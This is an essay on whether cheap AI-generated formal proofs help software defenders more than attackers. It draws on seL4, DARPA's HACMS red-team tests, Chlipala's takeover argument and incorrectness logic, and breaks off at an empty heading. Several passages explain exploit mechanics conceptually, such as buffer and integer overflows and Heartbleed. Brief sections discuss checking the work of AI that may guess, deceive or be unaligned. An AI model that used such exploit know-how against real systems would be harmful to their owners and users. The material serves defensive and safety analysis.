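# Do machine-checkable AI outputs help defenders more than attackers?

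## What the claim says and the concepts behind it

A machine-checkable output is an AI output that an ordinary program can accept or reject without relying on the AI. The standard example is a formal proof about software. A person writes down precisely what a program must do, and an AI writes a mathematical argument, sometimes thousands of lines long, that the program does this on every input the argument covers. A small program called a proof checker accepts the argument only if every step is valid. Practitioners call this process formal verification. The checker applies the same test whether the proof comes from a careful mathematician or from an AI that guesses or deceives, so people can use the result without trusting the AI's competence or honesty.

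Several writers on computer security and AI safety therefore expect defenders of computer systems to gain more than attackers as AI makes machine-checkable work easier to produce. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a policy agenda, drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and researchers to rank what would most improve the security of AI systems. The list is intended to help tilt the advantage toward defenders, and it places formal verification of security properties ninth in importance. The ranking reflects expert opinion and does not measure who gains. Critics reply that attackers also produce work that a machine can check.

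### One small program and five terms

Suppose a program receives a visitor's name over the network, copies it into 16 bytes of memory and sends back a greeting. Right after those 16 bytes, the memory holds an address that tells the processor which instructions to run next. The programmer forgot to limit the length of the name, so a long name overwrites the address. This classic error is called a buffer overflow. The program illustrates each term that the dispute depends on.

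| Term | Meaning | In the greeting program |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A precise statement of what a program must or must not do | Whatever the name, the program writes it only within the 16 bytes. |
| Vulnerability | A flaw that lets someone make a system do what it should not | The copying loop never checks the length of the name. |
| Exploit | An input or program that uses a vulnerability to produce a forbidden effect | A 300-byte "name" replaces the stored address with one that the attacker chose. |
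| Trusted base | Everything a proof takes as given: the specification, the model of the machine, the checker and the unproved code around the program | The 16-byte rule, the description of the processor, the checker, and the network driver that delivers the name |
| Offense-defense balance | How much attackers must spend to succeed, compared with what defenders must spend to stop them | The price of finding a name that breaks in, against the price of adding a length check and proving the repaired program |

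### From proof-carrying code to AI

The idea of accepting work from an untrusted source because it comes with a proof predates today's AI. George Necula and Peter Lee developed it at Carnegie Mellon University in the 1990s for a narrower problem. An operating-system kernel, which has full control of the machine, can sometimes save a lot of time by running an application's code inside itself, but it has no reason to trust that code. A digital signature would show who wrote the code, but Necula objected in *Proof-Carrying Code* (1997) that this relies on personal authority, and that even trusted people make errors or act maliciously.

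*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) makes the supplier of a program prove that it is safe. The kernel's designer publishes a safety policy, which includes a procedure for turning any submitted program into a logical formula. If the formula can be proved, the program obeys the policy. The supplier computes the formula, proves it, and ships the proof with the code. The kernel's validator recomputes the formula from the code it receives and checks that the proof establishes it. If the proof passes, the kernel can run the code at full speed with no further checks. If someone alters the code in transit, the proof usually no longer matches it, and the validator rejects the package. In the rare cases where an altered package still passes, the altered code also obeys the policy.

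For the greeting program the formula is short. Let n be the length of the name and i the position of the byte that the program is copying, counted from zero. The flawed version copies a byte whenever i < n, so its supplier would have to prove:

*for all n and i: if i < n, then i < 16.*

This fails at n = 17 and i = 16. A sound logic has no proof of a false formula, so the supplier has nothing to send. The repaired version stops after 16 bytes, and the formula becomes:

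*for all n and i: if i < n and i < 16, then i < 16.*

That is plainly true, and it covers names of every length at once.

Real programs rarely produce such easy formulas. A program with a loop needs an invariant, a statement that remains true on every pass through the loop, and Necula considered finding invariants the main difficulty in producing these proofs. Checking the proofs was easier, and he reported that a naive implementation of the checker's rules took only a couple of pages of code. In Necula and Lee's experiment with packet filters, which are small programs that select which network messages an application receives, validating each filter took 1 to 3 milliseconds and had to be done only once. They generated those proofs automatically, but listed automation among the most serious obstacles to wider use.

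For decades, the work of writing proofs was an obstacle to formal verification. In *Prediction*, the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann (2025) gives the example of seL4, an operating-system kernel that researchers had formally verified by 2009. The kernel had 8,700 lines of C code. Its proof took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines, or about 23 lines of proof for every line of code. He argues that for most software, bugs cost less than proofs would have.

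Language models change that calculation because they can take the supplier's place. A model may well write a nonsensical proof, but Kleppmann thinks this does little harm because the checker rejects it and the model has to try again. In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) ran such a loop, with AI agents writing security software in Ada/SPARK, a programming language with a verification tool. The tool proved 49,280 formulas that the code has to satisfy, called proof obligations, and Philipp estimates that supervision cost 20 to 40 times less than in comparable verification by hand. The tool also missed some defects, which only tests or human reviewers found.

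Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably safe systems*, applied the idea of proof-carrying code to AI whose aims may be hostile. They point out that a proof's validity does not depend on whether the system that wrote it is aligned, meaning that its goals match those of its users. They base a much larger proposal for controlling advanced AI on this point, but only the point itself matters to the dispute about attackers and defenders.

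This arrangement shifts trust to the checker and the specification. A checker is easier to trust if it is small and if independent versions of it exist. Lean, a widely used proof assistant, has a small trusted core called the kernel, and slides from Lean (2026) list alternative kernels that other programmers wrote independently in different languages. A disagreement between two kernels about a proof reveals a bug in at least one of them.

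A second checker does not help if the specification is wrong. MIT lecture notes state that Lean can verify that a proof establishes a stated proposition, but humans remain responsible for whether it is the proposition they meant to prove. They have less to check than the whole proof, because according to *Asking the Right Question* (2026), a reader has to understand the statement, the definitions and the assumptions, but can leave the proof's individual lines to the machine. A short statement can still mislead. Tegmark and Omohundro consider it quite easy to specify that nobody can gain access to a computer without valid credentials, but a system that admits a thief with a stolen password satisfies that specification. *Beliefs about formal methods and AI safety* states that a proof gives assurance that a program meets its specification, but not that the specification matches the world.

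### The three premises

The claim that checkable outputs favor defenders comes down to this:

1. Defenders can use proofs to remove flaws from their systems.
2. Attackers need no certificates, because an exploit works or fails whether or not anyone has proved anything about it.
3. Making checkable work cheap therefore helps defenders more than attackers.

Premise 1 draws on an old complaint about security, that an attacker often needs only one vulnerability while a defender has to block them all. *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* starts from this asymmetry and contrasts testing with proof. A tester can run many cases that all end well and still miss an unlimited number that do not, whereas a proof covers every execution. Adam Chlipala, a formal-methods researcher, made a similar case before language models could write proofs. Chlipala (2018) wrote in *The Surprising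 Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* that security looks like an arms race in which defenders learn from each attack in time for the next, and that formal methods could change that.

This has some practical support. Brookings describes a test in which DARPA, the US military's research agency, loaded flight-control software built with formal methods into a helicopter and invited expert hackers to break in. They failed to gain control, although hackers with that kind of direct access nearly always succeed. The test shows that the software withstood the attacks those hackers tried, and the argument for proofs is that they also cover attacks nobody tried.

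Premise 1 needs refining because a proof does not remove a bug by itself. When the owner of the greeting program tries to prove the 16-byte rule, the attempt fails at n = 17, and the owner then repairs the loop. The benefit depends on someone who wants the proof, can change the code and gets the new version onto the machines that run it.

Advocates tend to assume premise 2 without arguing for it, perhaps because it looks obvious that an attacker who sends a 300-byte name doesn't have to convince anyone. But attackers who don't need certificates can still benefit from easy checking, for example by learning at once whether an exploit works. Premise 3 follows only if attackers gain less from checking than defenders do, and neither of the other premises establishes that.

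### Two readings that people confuse

People miss the gap in the argument partly because the claim has a narrow and a broad reading. On the narrow reading, only defenders use proofs, so making proofs easier to produce benefits only them. On the broad reading, defenders gain more than attackers from all kinds of easy checking taken together, including software tests, automated searches for inputs that crash a program, and trial runs of exploits on a copy of the target.

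The two readings need different evidence. Showing that attackers have little use for proofs is enough to support the narrow one, but it does not settle how much of the world's software will ever be proved safe or what else the same AI systems can do. A model that can prove the greeting program safe may also be able to break a thousand programs that nobody has proved safe, so the narrow reading can be true while attackers come out ahead overall. The broad reading could be true even with very few proofs, if defenders used AI to find and repair bugs before attackers could use them.

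Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, comes close to the broad reading. In a post of May 18, 2026, which appears in EtherWorld's *Vitalik Buterin Predicts AI-Secured Blockchain Future*, he rejected the view that AI bug-finding will make secure code impossible and called AI-assisted formal verification "a major part of the reason why." In a longer essay in *Vitalik*, Buterin (2026) expects a difficult transition and then a state more favorable to defenders than the past was. He credits this to formal verification and also to memory-safe programming languages (which prevent errors like the one in the greeting program), sandboxing and better testing. He notes that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, has expressed a similar hope without mentioning formal verification. His main evidence is a long decline in the number of software vulnerabilities. Much of that decline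 came before AI systems could find bugs on their own, so it is weak evidence of how the two sides will fare once both have such systems.

Hamidreza Saghir makes the main counterargument to the broad reading in a blog post, *The verification asymmetry* (2026). Saghir argues that one successful run of an exploit proves that a flaw exists, whereas showing that no flaw remains means ruling out every possible attack. Developers can train AI most effectively where success gives a quick and clear signal, so easy checking may improve attackers' tools faster than defenders'.

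Saghir writes that nobody can check the defender's kind of claim, though he also concedes that formal proof could settle it and doubts that the method scales. He is wrong that nobody can check such a claim for the greeting program. "No name of any length writes outside the 16 bytes" is a claim about every possible name, and a checker can settle it in a moment. His objection is stronger against the claim that nobody can harm the system in any way, because proving that would require a specification of every kind of harm and a model of the hardware and the staff. Much of the dispute is about how much of a real system the provable statements can cover.

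### What it means to favor a side

The phrase "offense-defense balance" comes from international relations, where Robert Jervis proposed the idea in 1978 as a way to judge how likely states are to fight. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, found that writers on cyber conflict use it for several different quantities: the incentive to attack, the money each side spends, the damage done, and the difficulty or inconvenience of staying safe. Even spending is hard to estimate, as the figures Lohn had earlier collected for the cost of offensive operations differ by six orders of magnitude. He concludes that a single definition is probably neither feasible nor desirable, and that the useful question is whether a new technology shifts the balance.

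For checkable outputs, the cost of attack, the number of breaches and the size of the losses all matter, and they can move in opposite directions. In an invented example, finding a way into the greeting program costs an attacker $10,000, and repairing it and proving it safe costs its owner $100,000. AI then cuts the attacker's cost to $1,000 and the owner's to $2,000. Attacks now cost a tenth as much, but the balance has moved toward the defender, who used to spend ten dollars for every dollar the attacker spent and now spends two.

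The number of breaches falls only if owners spend the $2,000. Owners who don't face attackers who can now break in for a tenth of the old price. Losses also depend on whether attackers whom the proof keeps out of the greeting program move on to the payroll system next to it.

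## How a proof rules out attacks that nobody has listed

Defenders can rely on proofs only if a proof also rules out attacks its author never thought of. The easiest way to see whether it does is to work through a small program in full.

### A length field that the sender controls

Consider a routine that receives messages over a network. Each message begins with two bytes that state the length of the text after them, and the sender fills in those two bytes. The routine has a buffer, a reserved stretch of memory, with room for 64 bytes of text. It works like this:

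1. Read the length field and call it *len*. Two bytes can hold any number from 0 to 65,535.
2. Add 2 for the length field itself and store the sum in a two-byte variable called *total*.
3. If *total* is more than 66, reject the message.
4. Otherwise, copy *len* bytes of text into the buffer, starting at place 0.

Unlike the greeting program, this one has a check, because its programmer saw the danger. The check looks right because 64 bytes of text and 2 bytes of length make 66. But a two-byte variable cannot hold a number above 65,535, so past that limit it starts again from 0.

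| Length field | *total* as stored | Check in step 3 | Bytes written past the buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 64 | 66 | passes | 0 |
| 65 | 67 | rejects | 0 |
| 65,533 | 65,535 | rejects | 0 |
| 65,534 | 0 | passes | 65,470 |
| 65,535 | 1 | passes | 65,471 |

The routine handles all but two of the 65,536 possible lengths correctly, so ordinary tests would probably miss the flaw. A tester who tried some normal messages, the lengths 64 and 65, and a thousand random lengths would have about a 3 percent chance of hitting a bad value. An experienced tester would find the flaw by trying the largest possible length, and testing every length would also be feasible. But with an eight-byte length field, trying every value at a billion per second would take more than 500 years.

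A proof starts from a specification, here that the routine never writes outside the buffer, whatever the message. The buffer's places run from 0 to 63, so every write to a place *i* must satisfy *i < 64*. Because the copying happens in a loop, the proof also needs an invariant. Let *i* be the number of bytes copied so far, which is also the place where the next byte goes. The invariant is *i ≤ len* and *len ≤ 64*, and the proof has to establish three things about it:

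- When copying starts, *i* is 0, so the invariant holds if the check in step 3 guarantees that *len ≤ 64*.
- On each pass, the routine writes a byte only if *i < len*. Together with *len ≤ 64*, this gives *i < 64*, so the byte lands inside the buffer.
- After the write, *i* goes up by 1. It was less than *len* before, so it is now at most *len*, and the invariant still holds.

The conditions for each pass are true for all whole numbers. The condition for the start, written out in full, is:

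*for all len from 0 to 65,535: if (len + 2) mod 65,536 ≤ 66, then len ≤ 64.*

The "mod 65,536" describes the odometer effect. The formula is false for 65,534 and 65,535, so it has no proof, and many verification tools would show the programmer one of those values as a counterexample. Comparing *len* itself with 64 fixes the bug. The condition then becomes "if *len ≤ 64*, then *len ≤ 64*", which is trivially true.

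The proof now covers every message by induction. The invariant holds at the start and each pass preserves it, so it holds on every pass. Neither step depends on what the message says or who sent it. An attacker with a new idea still has to send a message, and the proof covers that message.

### Why a takeover would break the specification

"No write outside the buffer" excludes one kind of error, and attackers have many other ways to make a program run their instructions. In an SQL injection, a database executes a user's input as a command. Cross-site scripting does the same with JavaScript, usually in a web browser. After engineers made the classic buffer overflow harder to exploit, attackers developed return-oriented programming, which chains fragments of a program's own code into a sequence its programmers never intended. A specification that banned each technique by name would always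 lag behind the attackers.

In *Subversion resistance for free from formal verification* (2026), Adam Chlipala argues that nobody needs to list the possible attacks. He says formal-methods researchers already knew this but others have been slow to understand it. His argument is a proof by contradiction. Let *S* be the set of behaviors that the specification allows.

1. The proof establishes that, for every input, the program's behavior is in *S*.
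2. Suppose that an attacker can take over the program and run any code. Then, for any code the attacker chooses, some input makes the program behave as that code does.
3. Choose code whose behavior is outside *S*.
4. Some input now makes the program behave in a way that is outside *S*, which contradicts step 1.

So no input can give an attacker that power. The specification excludes the takeover even though its author never thought about code injection.

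Chlipala gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. Its specification might define the correct sum for every request, or only require every answer to be positive. Proving that the service meets either specification rules out a takeover, because an attacker in control of the service could make it answer zero. This holds even if the attacker would rather keep the sums correct and use the machine to send spam, because the hole that let in the spam program would also let in a program that answers zero. Chlipala also mentions a real case, a small internet-connected device whose specification described only how its network protocol should work. The proof still ruled out a crafted packet that would recruit the device into a botnet, a network of hijacked machines.

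### Where the argument stops

Step 3 requires a specification that forbids something the attacker's code could do. If the adding service can only send back a single byte, "every answer is between 0 and 255" forbids nothing, and proving it would not help against a takeover. Chlipala considers the requirement mild, since any useful specification rules out some behavior.

The proof also has to describe the machine on which the takeover would happen. A proof that the adding service is correct as a mathematical function is valid, but a function has no memory for an attacker to overwrite. The proof therefore does not cover the compiled program, where an overflow can happen. The benefit that Chlipala describes requires a proof about the code that runs.

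Step 2 assumes an attacker who can run any code, but many attacks give the attacker much less power. In the repaired message routine, a sender can put 64 in the length field and then send only 2 bytes of text. The routine copies those 2 bytes and the next 62 bytes of memory. Every write lands inside the buffer, so the proof still holds. If the program later sends the text back, the sender receives 62 bytes of data that may belong to someone else. Heartbleed, a flaw that researchers found in the OpenSSL encryption library in 2014, worked much like this. Fisher, Launchbury and Richards (2017), in *The HACMS program*, attribute it to a missing bounds check and note that attackers could extract secret keys without leaving a trace. The attackers did not need control of the program, so Chlipala's contradiction does not arise. To exclude the leak, the specification must also require that the routine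 never reads beyond the bytes that arrived.

Chlipala extends the argument to partial interference. If an attacker can overwrite some stored data, he reasons, then either the data was unimportant or the attacker can use it to push the program outside its specification. This works as long as "important" means "able to affect something in the specification". But a secret key can leak while every specified output stays correct. He acknowledges one version of this problem, timing leaks, in which an attacker learns secrets from how long a program takes to run.

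The specification also needs a clause that rules out denial of service, because a service that never answers still satisfies "every sum that the service returns is correct." This clause has to be a liveness property, which requires that something eventually happens, such as an answer to every valid request.

For software with learned components, Chlipala limits the claim to cases where those components are implementation details behind an ordinary specification. His example is a shopping agent with a bug that makes it keep repeating its last order. Trying to prove even the weak rule "never place an order beyond the credit limit" would expose the bug, because the proof must cover every order the agent might repeat, including enormous ones. In much of current AI, however, the learned system itself does the work that a specification would have to describe.

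### Three strengths of specification

How much a proof excludes depends on what its author chose to prove. The table applies three common choices to the message routine.

| Specification | For the message routine | Excludes | Leaves possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| No crash | No message makes the program stop with an error. | Messages that shut the program down | A stray write that changes a neighboring value but does not stop the program; leaked memory |
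| Memory safety | Every read and write stays within the message or the buffer. | Buffer overflows, leaks like Heartbleed, and takeovers that begin with a memory error | Obeying commands from strangers; copying the text in the wrong order; SQL injection further on |
| Full correctness | The buffer ends up with exactly the text that the sender sent, and the routine rejects every malformed message. | All of the above, as far as the specification describes the right behavior | Anything the specification omits, such as how long the routine takes |

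By Chlipala's reasoning, even the weakest of these should exclude a complete takeover, since an attacker who can run any code can also make the program crash. That holds for a proof that no input can crash the program for any reason, but the tools that handle large amounts of code usually prove something narrower. Fisher and colleagues describe INFER, which Facebook ran over its entire mobile code base in four hours and over a single change in under ten minutes. To run that fast, it proved only the absence of null pointer exceptions (attempts to use data at an address that holds none) and of resource leaks. A program free of both can still crash for another reason, and an attacker can still take it over.

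*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?*, an essay on what AI could add to verification, puts memory errors at 70 percent of all security vulnerabilities. Programmers can prevent most of these errors by writing in a memory-safe language, without proving anything themselves. Proving that a program is fully correct takes much more work. Fisher and colleagues estimated in 2017 that the interactive proof assistants used for such proofs could handle programs of around 100,000 lines, and only when used by people with doctoral-level training.

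### What the seL4 proofs cover

The seL4 microkernel is the best-known system with a proof of full correctness. It contains only the most basic kernel functions, while drivers, file systems and applications run outside it with limited rights. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind seL4, counted 7,500 of the original 8,700 lines of C as verified.

The main theorem has the form that Chlipala's argument depends on. Researchers wrote an abstract specification of what the kernel does and proved that the C code can only behave in ways that the specification allows. A kernel could match a bad specification, so they also proved that the specification has properties people want, including integrity (an application cannot change data without authorization) and confidentiality (it cannot learn another application's information without authorization). *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an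 OS Microkernel* (Klein, Andronick and colleagues, 2014) describes a further proof that connects the C code to the binary that the processor runs, so users no longer have to trust the compiler.

Much of seL4's security came as a by-product of proving the code correct, without anyone having to specify each error separately. seL4's *What the Proof Implies* lists errors that correctness rules out, including buffer overflows, null pointer errors, memory leaks and arithmetic overflows like the one in the message routine.

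Published figures for the effort differ because they include different work. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, gives 11 person-years for the correctness proof alone. Fisher and colleagues add 9 for research and reusable proof tools, which brings the total to the 20 that Kleppmann cites. They also add 2 for designing and writing the kernel. As the kernel and the list of proved properties have grown, so have the proofs, to 480,000 lines by 2014 and well over a million by 2026.

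*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* infers from limited data that the effort of a proof grows with the square of the amount of code. Its favorable estimate is that repeating the seL4 proof would take 8 person-years, so by this rule proving the 40 million lines of Linux would take 128 million person-years. The rule is a rough guide at best, and Heiser notes that dividing software into modules can reduce the growth. He also thinks an effort as large as seL4's makes sense only for software that many systems can reuse.

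Each theorem depends on assumptions, and seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists them:

- The assembly code, about 340 lines in the Arm version, is correct.
- The hardware behaves as the formal model describes, and nobody has tampered with it.
- The kernel manages the processor's caches and address-translation buffer correctly.
- The 1,200 lines of startup code leave the kernel in the right initial state.
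- The researchers found every condition under which the kernel's own memory accesses behave normally. The proof checker does not force this list to be complete.
- Devices that can write to memory directly, without going through the processor, are absent or behave properly.
- For confidentiality only, the model includes every channel through which information can leak. The project knows this to be false, because the model leaves out timing.

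The proofs also apply only to particular builds. According to seL4's *Verified Configurations*, none of the verified builds takes into account address translation for devices, debugging interfaces or startup. Heiser adds that as of March 2026 the proofs held only for a single processor core. They therefore do not cover seL4 running on several cores at once. In July 2026 seL4 (2026) announced a correctness proof for the kernel's real-time variant on 64-bit RISC-V processors, while the equivalent proof for 64-bit Arm was still in progress.

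The kernel's known defects have turned up where these assumptions would lead one to look. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in the verified code since researchers completed the proof in 2009. Over the same period, people have found small defects in every class of unverified code that verified builds rely on, including the startup code, and in the assumptions about hardware. The July 2026 release fixed another possible kernel crash, in cache maintenance operations on older Arm processors. The project is reporting on its own work, but it publishes its faults as well as its successes.

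### Six weeks against a drone and a helicopter

The helicopter test that Brookings describes was part of DARPA's High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS) program, which had three 18-month phases. Researchers rebuilt the software of several vehicles with formal methods, and a red team of professional penetration testers tried to break in before the work began and after each phase. The program assumed that attackers knew the full design and source code but had no physical access to the vehicle, and that the hardware was correct. Fisher writes in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team also took part in the design meetings.

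The aircraft were a small commercial quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly without a pilot. Fisher and colleagues, and Cofer, Gacek and colleagues (2018), in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*, report these results:

| Stage | What the red team had | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the program's changes | Documentation and source code | Six weeks | Took over the quadcopter in flight; compromised the helicopter within an hour |
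| After phase 1, quadcopter | Full source code and design documents, wireless attacks only | Six weeks | Found no way in |
| After phase 2, both aircraft | The same, plus administrator rights on the part of the onboard computer that ran Linux and the camera software | Six weeks | Could not break in remotely, leave that part or disturb the flight |
| Phase 3, helicopter in flight | An infected USB maintenance device and malicious code in the camera software | Flight demonstrations | Both attacks failed |

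In phase 1 the researchers proved three properties of the whole quadcopter. Its software was memory safe, it dropped every message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials, and every valid message that reached it eventually got to the motor controller. The third, a liveness property, deliberately covers only messages that reach the quadcopter, because nothing on board can force a message through a jammed radio link. Cofer and colleagues also assumed that an authorized user may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, so the proofs could not rule out an attack by someone with an authorized user's identity.

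For phase 2, the researchers installed seL4 on the communications computer and divided it into two partitions. One held the security-critical code, and the other held Linux and the camera software, both unverified. With administrator rights on the Linux side, the red team destroyed the camera software while the quadcopter was flying, and everything critical to flight kept working. DARPA repeated the test on the helicopter with two test pilots aboard, according to DARPA's *HACMS*, and the attackers again could not get out of their partition. The engineers accepted an unverified commercial operating system on the helicopter's flight computer because the seL4 computer stood between it and the outside world.

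DARPA writes that to this day nobody has hacked the system. Draper Laboratory, which led the red team, gave a less sweeping account in its final report, *The Fracture Project* (2017). It credits the researchers with an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack, but adds that vulnerabilities remained in the final vehicles. Some came from specifications that did not match what people wanted. One aircraft could leave the area its software was supposed to keep it in, and attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles because its software had a poor model of how fast it could brake. Other vulnerabilities were in communications, much of which the program had put out of scope early on. Non-experts also misused the tools and believed they had guarantees they did not have.

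Both accounts can be true. Cofer and colleagues quote the red team's conclusion that the verified components it assessed in the final phase had no memory corruption or isolation failures. The attacks that Draper Laboratory lists succeeded against things that had not been proved, or that had been proved in the wrong form.

It is harder to judge how much of the improvement came from the proofs. The original quadcopter took commands over an unencrypted link, so authentication would have stopped that hijacking without any proof. Air & Space Forces Magazine describes a demonstration in which attackers got into an unprotected quadcopter through a flaw in its camera software, overwrote its encryption keys and flew it back to their base. Separating the camera from the keys would have blocked this route, provided the separation held.

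The test with administrator rights is better evidence for the proofs, because the attackers were already inside and only seL4's isolation kept them from the flight controls. But HACMS did not test a vehicle with the same partitions on an unproved kernel, which might also have lasted six weeks. In 2021, DARPA invited attendees of the DEF CON hacker conference to try to steal a drone protected by seL4, and Heiser reports that nobody succeeded.

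## Why a working exploit is its own proof

Within its first hour, the red team showed that the HACMS helicopter had a flaw. Six later weeks of failed attacks were weaker evidence that it had none, because an attack might have succeeded in a seventh week. Critics who think checkable outputs favor attackers start from this difference between showing that a system has a flaw and showing that it has none.

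### One input against all inputs

Write *P* for a program, *x* for an input, and *Bad(P, x)* for "*P* does something forbidden when it receives *x*". The two claims are:

- *P* has a flaw: there is an *x* for which *Bad(P, x)* is true.
- *P* has no flaw: for every *x*, *Bad(P, x)* is false.

A single input that triggers a flaw, called a witness, proves that the flaw exists. In the message routine, the length 65,534 is a witness, and anyone can check this by sending a message with that length and watching the routine write past its buffer. Even a million harmless messages don't prove that the next one will be harmless.

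If a program has a flaw, a computer can in principle confirm it by searching. It runs the program on one input for one step, then on two inputs for two steps each, then on three inputs for three steps, and so on. Every input eventually gets as much time as it needs, so the search will find an input that makes the program misbehave if one exists. If none exists, the search never ends, and having found nothing so far never proves that the program has no flaw.

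No procedure can tell, for every program, whether some input makes it write outside its buffer. This follows from Alan Turing's 1936 proof that no procedure can tell, for every program, whether it will ever stop. Suppose a procedure could answer the overflow question for every program. Take any program *Q* and build a new program that runs *Q* in a simulation, where *Q* cannot touch the real memory, and writes outside its own buffer if *Q* ever stops. The new program has the flaw exactly when *Q* stops, so the procedure would also solve Turing's problem, which is impossible. The same construction works for any other forbidden behavior.

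Strictly speaking, this applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory. *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out that if a function has a limited number of possible inputs, a tester can prove it correct by trying them all. That soon becomes impractical, as with the eight-byte length field. In *On the reliability of programs*, Edsger Dijkstra calculated that trying every input on a machine that multiplied 27-bit numbers would take 30,000 years. He concluded that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence, and Saghir bases his argument about AI on this.

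AI improves the search for exploits, but a failed search still doesn't prove that code is secure. Some developers now check their code by having an AI attack it. Livshits (2026) argues in *LLMs + Security = Trouble* that when such an attack finds nothing, this is weak evidence that the code has no flaws. Serious flaws often sit behind long chains of unusual conditions, which the AI may not have reached. The defender's tool also has a limited budget and must not disrupt the system, while a real attacker may have a stronger model or keep going for longer.

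### A proof is a witness too

Dijkstra's remark about testing was the first half of his argument. He said that a tester has to try everything only as long as the program is a black box. Somebody who looks inside can often show that if certain cases work, all the others must work as well. When that reasoning is written out in a formal language, it is a finite text, and the defender's claim takes a new form:

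*There is a text p that the proof checker accepts as a proof that P meets the specification S.*

This is now the same kind of claim as the attacker's. One example of *p* is enough to prove it, a program can check the example, and an AI can search for one by trial and error. The evidence may fit on a page even though the defender's claim covers infinitely many cases.

The symmetry is not quite perfect, because a flaw of this kind always has an input that triggers it, while every reliable proof system leaves some safe programs without a proof. If some reliable system had a proof for every safe program, a computer could search through inputs and possible proofs side by side. The first search would succeed for any flawed program and the second for any safe one, so together they would decide for every program whether it has the flaw, which no procedure can do.

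This limit is usually acceptable to defenders because it applies to procedures that must work on every program, including programs built to defeat them. An owner can reject a program that is hard to prove correct and ask for another that does the same job. In the message routine, comparing *len* itself with 64 made the condition trivial to prove. Dijkstra likewise proposed that programmers stop looking for ways to prove arbitrary programs correct and instead write "intellectually manageable programs". UT Austin's *Words of wisdom*, a page of course material, quotes his 1972 advice that a program and its proof should "grow hand in hand".

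AI makes that advice easier to follow, since a model that writes both the code and the proof can discard a version that turns out to be awkward to prove. Attackers must take the target as it is. This helps defenders with new code and with small parts that somebody is willing to rewrite, but it does little for the owner of a large old system who can't start again.

An attacker sometimes needs two runs of a program to prove a flaw. *An Under-Approximate Relational Logic* (2020) covers errors that appear only when you compare two runs. For example, if a program takes longer to reject one password than another, each run looks correct alone, and only the pair shows the flaw. Some other flaws can't be proved even by a pair of runs. A service that hasn't answered for an hour might still answer in the next minute, so a tester who wants to show that a message silences it has to choose a deadline.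 In most break-ins, though, something forbidden happens at a definite moment, so one run is enough to show it.

### Proving a flaw without running the program

It can be hard to get a large program into the exact state where it fails, so researchers have also developed ways to prove that a flaw exists without running the program. Peter O'Hearn set out the best-known one in *Incorrectness logic* (2019), which he describes as the counterpart to the logic Tony Hoare published in 1969 for proving programs correct.

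Both logics make statements with three parts: a description *A* of the state before the program runs, the program *P*, and a description *B* of the state afterwards. As *Gradual Exact Logic* (2024) defines them:

- In Hoare's logic, *{A} P {B}* means that whenever *P* starts in a state that fits *A* and finishes, the final state fits *B*. *B* may also include states that never occur.
- In incorrectness logic, *[A] P [B]* means that *P* can really reach every state that fits *B* from some state that fits *A*. *B* may leave out states that do occur.

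Suppose *x* can start at any value from 1 to 10, and an instruction adds 1 to it. In Hoare's logic, "afterwards, *x* is positive" is a valid description because it is true of every possible result, even though it also allows 500, which never occurs. The same description is invalid in incorrectness logic because it allows 500. "Afterwards, *x* is 3" is valid in incorrectness logic but invalid in Hoare's logic, because *x* could also be 7. A safety proof has to cover every possible result, but a bug report only has to describe results that can occur.

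Incorrectness logic makes bug reports easier to produce for large programs. *Outcome Logic* (2023) explains that the logic lets a user drop some possible outcomes from the description and keep a valid statement. A tool can therefore follow three of a program's thousand paths and still report a real error on one of them, while a proof of safety has to account for all thousand. According to *Sufficient Incorrectness Logic* (2023), O'Hearn proved that a statement in his incorrectness logic is provable if and only if it is valid, so an error that the logic proves is a true alarm.

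Le, Raad and colleagues (2022), in *Finding Real Bugs in Big Programs with Incorrectness Logic*, turned the idea into a tool called Pulse-X and ran it on OpenSSL, the library that had contained Heartbleed. It found 15 previously unknown memory errors, which the maintainers have since fixed. According to Le's (2022) slides about the work, one OpenSSL developer at first called a report a false positive because he believed that the memory function involved never returns when it fails.

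The team also had to decide which real errors deserved a developer's time, so it separated errors that occur however the program calls a function from errors that need a particular caller. The second group matters for security because every statement in the logic starts from some condition *A*. If no attacker can bring about *A*, the flaw is harmless even though the proof is correct.

That caution applies to a study of code written by AI. Blain and Noiseux (2026), in *Broken by Default*, gave 500 programming requests from areas where security matters to seven widely used models, such as GPT-4o and Claude Haiku 4.5. They ran their company's analysis tool, COBALT, on the 3,500 results. The tool works in three steps:

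1. It looks for a suspicious pattern, for example code that multiplies a number *n* by the size of one item to decide how much memory to reserve.
2. It writes down the condition under which the pattern goes wrong. Here the product must be too big for 32 bits and start again from 0, like the sum in the message routine.
3. It passes the condition to Z3, a solver that searches for values that make a formula true. A value that Z3 finds is the witness.

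COBALT flagged 55.8 percent of the results, and Z3 found witnesses for 1,055 of them. In a smaller trial with 50 of the requests, explicitly asking the models for secure code lowered the flagged share only from 64.8 to 60.8 percent.

Blain and Noiseux describe the 1,055 cases as proven exploitable, which is more than Z3 established. Z3 showed that a formula has a solution, and their tool derived the formula from a pattern in the code. This does not show that anything in a real system would ever pass such a large *n* to the code. The formula also assumes 32-bit arithmetic, and a 64-bit machine normally has enough room for the product in their example. Blain and Noiseux report that six standard security tools together missed 88 of 90 such cases, and they take this as a gap in those tools. But some of the tools report an overflow only when they can trace *n* back to an outsider, so part of the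 gap may be a disagreement about what counts as a flaw.

Blain and Noiseux then selected seven findings and built small test programs around them. Six showed the predicted flaw when run. Four were memory errors, one was a password that the testers recovered from its stored form, and one was a database query that returned every record. The Python version they used blocked the seventh. These six runs are better evidence than the solver's results, although seven cases that the tool's own makers picked cannot show how many of the 1,055 would hold up.

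### What the machine looks for

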